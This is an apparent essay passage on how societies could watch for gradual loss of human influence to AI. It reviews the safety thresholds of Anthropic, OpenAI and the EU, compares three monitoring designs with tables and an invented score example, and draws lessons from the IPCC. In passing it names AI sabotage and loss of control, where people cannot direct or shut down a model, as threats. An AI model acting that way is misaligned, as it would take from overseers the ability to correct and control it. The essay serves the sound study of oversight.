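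This supports watching crunch time closely, but it changes what people should watch for. They would need a record of everything they had handed to AI, with a date for deciding whether to take each thing back.

Finally, a permanent alarm becomes less effective. In 2002 the American government introduced a five-colour scale for the terrorist threat. The national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours, and an official review in 2009 found that much of the public had become indifferent. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that expire unless officials renew them. Watching for 30 years would also probably produce more false alarms than watching for two.

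These arguments are stronger against 30 years of warnings than against 30 years of measurement. Statistics offices publish unemployment figures every month, and people don't treat each release as an alarm.

### What current safety rules look for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four thresholds that call for stronger precautions:

- AI could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
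- AI could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

The third is the closest to gradual disempowerment, because it includes reliance and might eventually apply to AI in government. But the danger it covers is still sabotage. If a finance ministry came to depend completely on AI that never misbehaved, the developer should argue under this policy that the AI would not commit sabotage, but would not have to show that the officials could manage without it.

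A company can measure change against a fixed baseline, as Anthropic does in its fourth threshold. One way to meet this threshold is for AI progress to double, partly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. None of the thresholds includes a similar comparison for human influence.

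Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it gives priority to, and that it studies AI's effects on society separately. It also publishes regular risk reports, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says come out every three to six months. These reports could include figures on dependence. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company.

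Even thresholds for dangerous capabilities can be hard to apply. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that in biology, for example, Anthropic's tests could neither demonstrate a high risk nor rule one out. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped the automatic pause in February 2026. Some observers feared that under the new policy risk could rise gradually, without any single point that would trigger an alarm.

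In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Eight days before the announcement, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic had warned only that it might be getting close. If this was the start of crunch time, the company identified it partly by forecasting, and nothing visible happened that day. Deciding when crunch time is over could require a similar judgement.

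OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A new category has to pass several tests, one of which is that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment might pass that test, because it could be irreversible. It would have more trouble with two others:

- The risk must be measurable, and nobody yet has an accepted way to measure human influence.
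- The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. People could lose nearly all their influence while staying healthy and getting richer.

In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through other policies. The company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so later versions may differ.

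The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is somewhat broader. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks from their most advanced models: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A country could become unable to function without a model that people can still reliably direct, change and shut down. Companies must also look for other risks to society, and the code's examples include harm to democratic processes and concentration of power. This requirement could cover gradual disempowerment, but a company could reasonably conclude that no single one of its models was responsible.

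These arrangements therefore respond mainly to dangerous capabilities and incidents, and none has a trigger for cumulative dependence. The agency evaluations that Moon and Boudreaux propose would help fill this gap. Sanchaita Hazra and her colleagues argued more broadly in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) that AI safety's narrow focus neglects people's livelihoods and agency. The lack of a trigger for dependence is partly reasonable, because a developer can test its own model for knowledge of weapons but can't easily find out how many officials across a country have stopped reading what AI writes for them. Governments are better placed to find out.

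### Three ways to keep watch

People could watch for a loss of control in three ways. Event triggers start precautions when an incident happens or a test result crosses a threshold. An intensive watch devotes many people and a lot of money to one critical period. A standing review repeats the same measurements regularly and compares them with those from a fixed starting year.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | How it fails |
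|---|---|---|---|
| Event triggers | Dangerous capabilities, attacks and accidents | Gradual changes that cause no incident | Companies dispute whether they have crossed a threshold, or loosen it |
| Intensive watch | Fast changes, including a rush to delegate | Changes before and after the period | People start too late or declare the danger over too early |
| Standing review | Long declines | Sudden dangers between reviews, and anything nobody measures | Governments ignore the results or change the baseline |

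AI companies usually publish test results when they release a product. Cotra points out that with this kind of event trigger, a company could use a much more powerful system internally without the public knowing. She would prefer companies to publish their best internal results at fixed intervals, such as every three months, whether or not they had released anything.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend something close to a standing review. Governments and organisations would keep track of who belongs to their decisive coalitions, test whether they could restore human decision-making, and consider setting a minimum level of human participation in areas such as the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

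An invented example shows how the three designs could work together. In 2027 a government tests how many of its public services could run for a month without AI, and gives the result a baseline score of 100. The score falls by 3 points a year through 2030, by 15 points a year during crunch time in 2031 and 2032, and by 3 points a year after that.

| End of year | Score | Total fall since 2027 |
|---|---|---|
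| 2027 | 100 | 0 |
| 2030 | 91 | 9 |
| 2031 | 76 | 24 |
| 2032 | 61 | 39 |
| 2042 | 31 | 69 |

Event triggers might never go off, because the services keep running. An intensive watch that included this test could detect the rapid fall within weeks, but would cover only 30 of the 69 points lost by 2042. If a yearly review had an alarm at 20 points, the fall would set it off at the end of 2031, after most of that year's damage. The review would also need more alarms, for example at 40 and 60 points, which would go off in 2033 and 2039, long after the intensive watch had ended.

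### What standing review has done for climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed published research on a slow threat since 1988, rather than measuring the climate itself. Scientists assess the research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The panel commonly compares today's temperatures with the average for 1850 to 1900, which makes it harder for each generation to treat a warmer climate as normal.

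In 1990 the IPCC expected that scientists would need another decade or more to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally. In 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Its work informed the 1992 climate treaty and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. Emissions might have risen faster without the panel, but nobody can say by how much. Standing review helped governments agree on the facts, but it didn't get them to act quickly enough to stop emissions rising.

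A similar panel on human influence would have less data. Climate scientists had thermometer readings from the 19th century, but no country appears to publish figures on how often officials overrule AI. The closest existing equivalent, the *International AI Safety Report*, has summarised research on AI's capabilities and risks since January 2025 and, like the IPCC, relies on measurements made by others.

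The panel might also have to work much faster than the IPCC, which completes a full assessment about every six or seven years. If people lost 90% of their influence over ten years, losing the same share of what remained each year, they would have lost 80% by the end of the seventh. A review of human influence would therefore need to publish its main figures at least once a year, with longer assessments less often.

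### Which design suits which beliefs?

The best design depends on how fast people expect to lose influence and how easily they think they could recover it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Event triggers, because people can repair the damage afterwards | Intensive watch, with people and money ready before the period begins |
| Slow | Event triggers and an occasional review | Standing review, with a baseline set early |

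Davidson's view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* fits the "easy to reverse" column, while Kulveit and colleagues have more reason to want a standing review. Someone who expects an irreversible loss within five or ten years would need both that review and an intensive watch, because yearly figures might arrive too late.

People who are unsure could also combine a standing review with a short intensive watch. If the review cost 1 unit a year and the intensive watch cost 20, then 30 years of review would cost 30 units and two years of intensive watch would cost 40, for a total of 70. Keeping up the intensive watch for all 30 years would cost 600. The results of the review could help people decide when to begin and end the intensive watch.

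Someone who thinks a takeover is very likely could reasonably object to even a cheap review if it took scarce experts away from preventing one. But much of the review would be work for statisticians and auditors, while alignment needs machine-learning researchers. The review and alignment work would compete more directly for politicians' attention, though a government could reduce that competition by making the review a routine duty of its statistics office. The government could put off most of the analysis, but not the first measurements, because nobody could later test how well today's public services would have run without AI.
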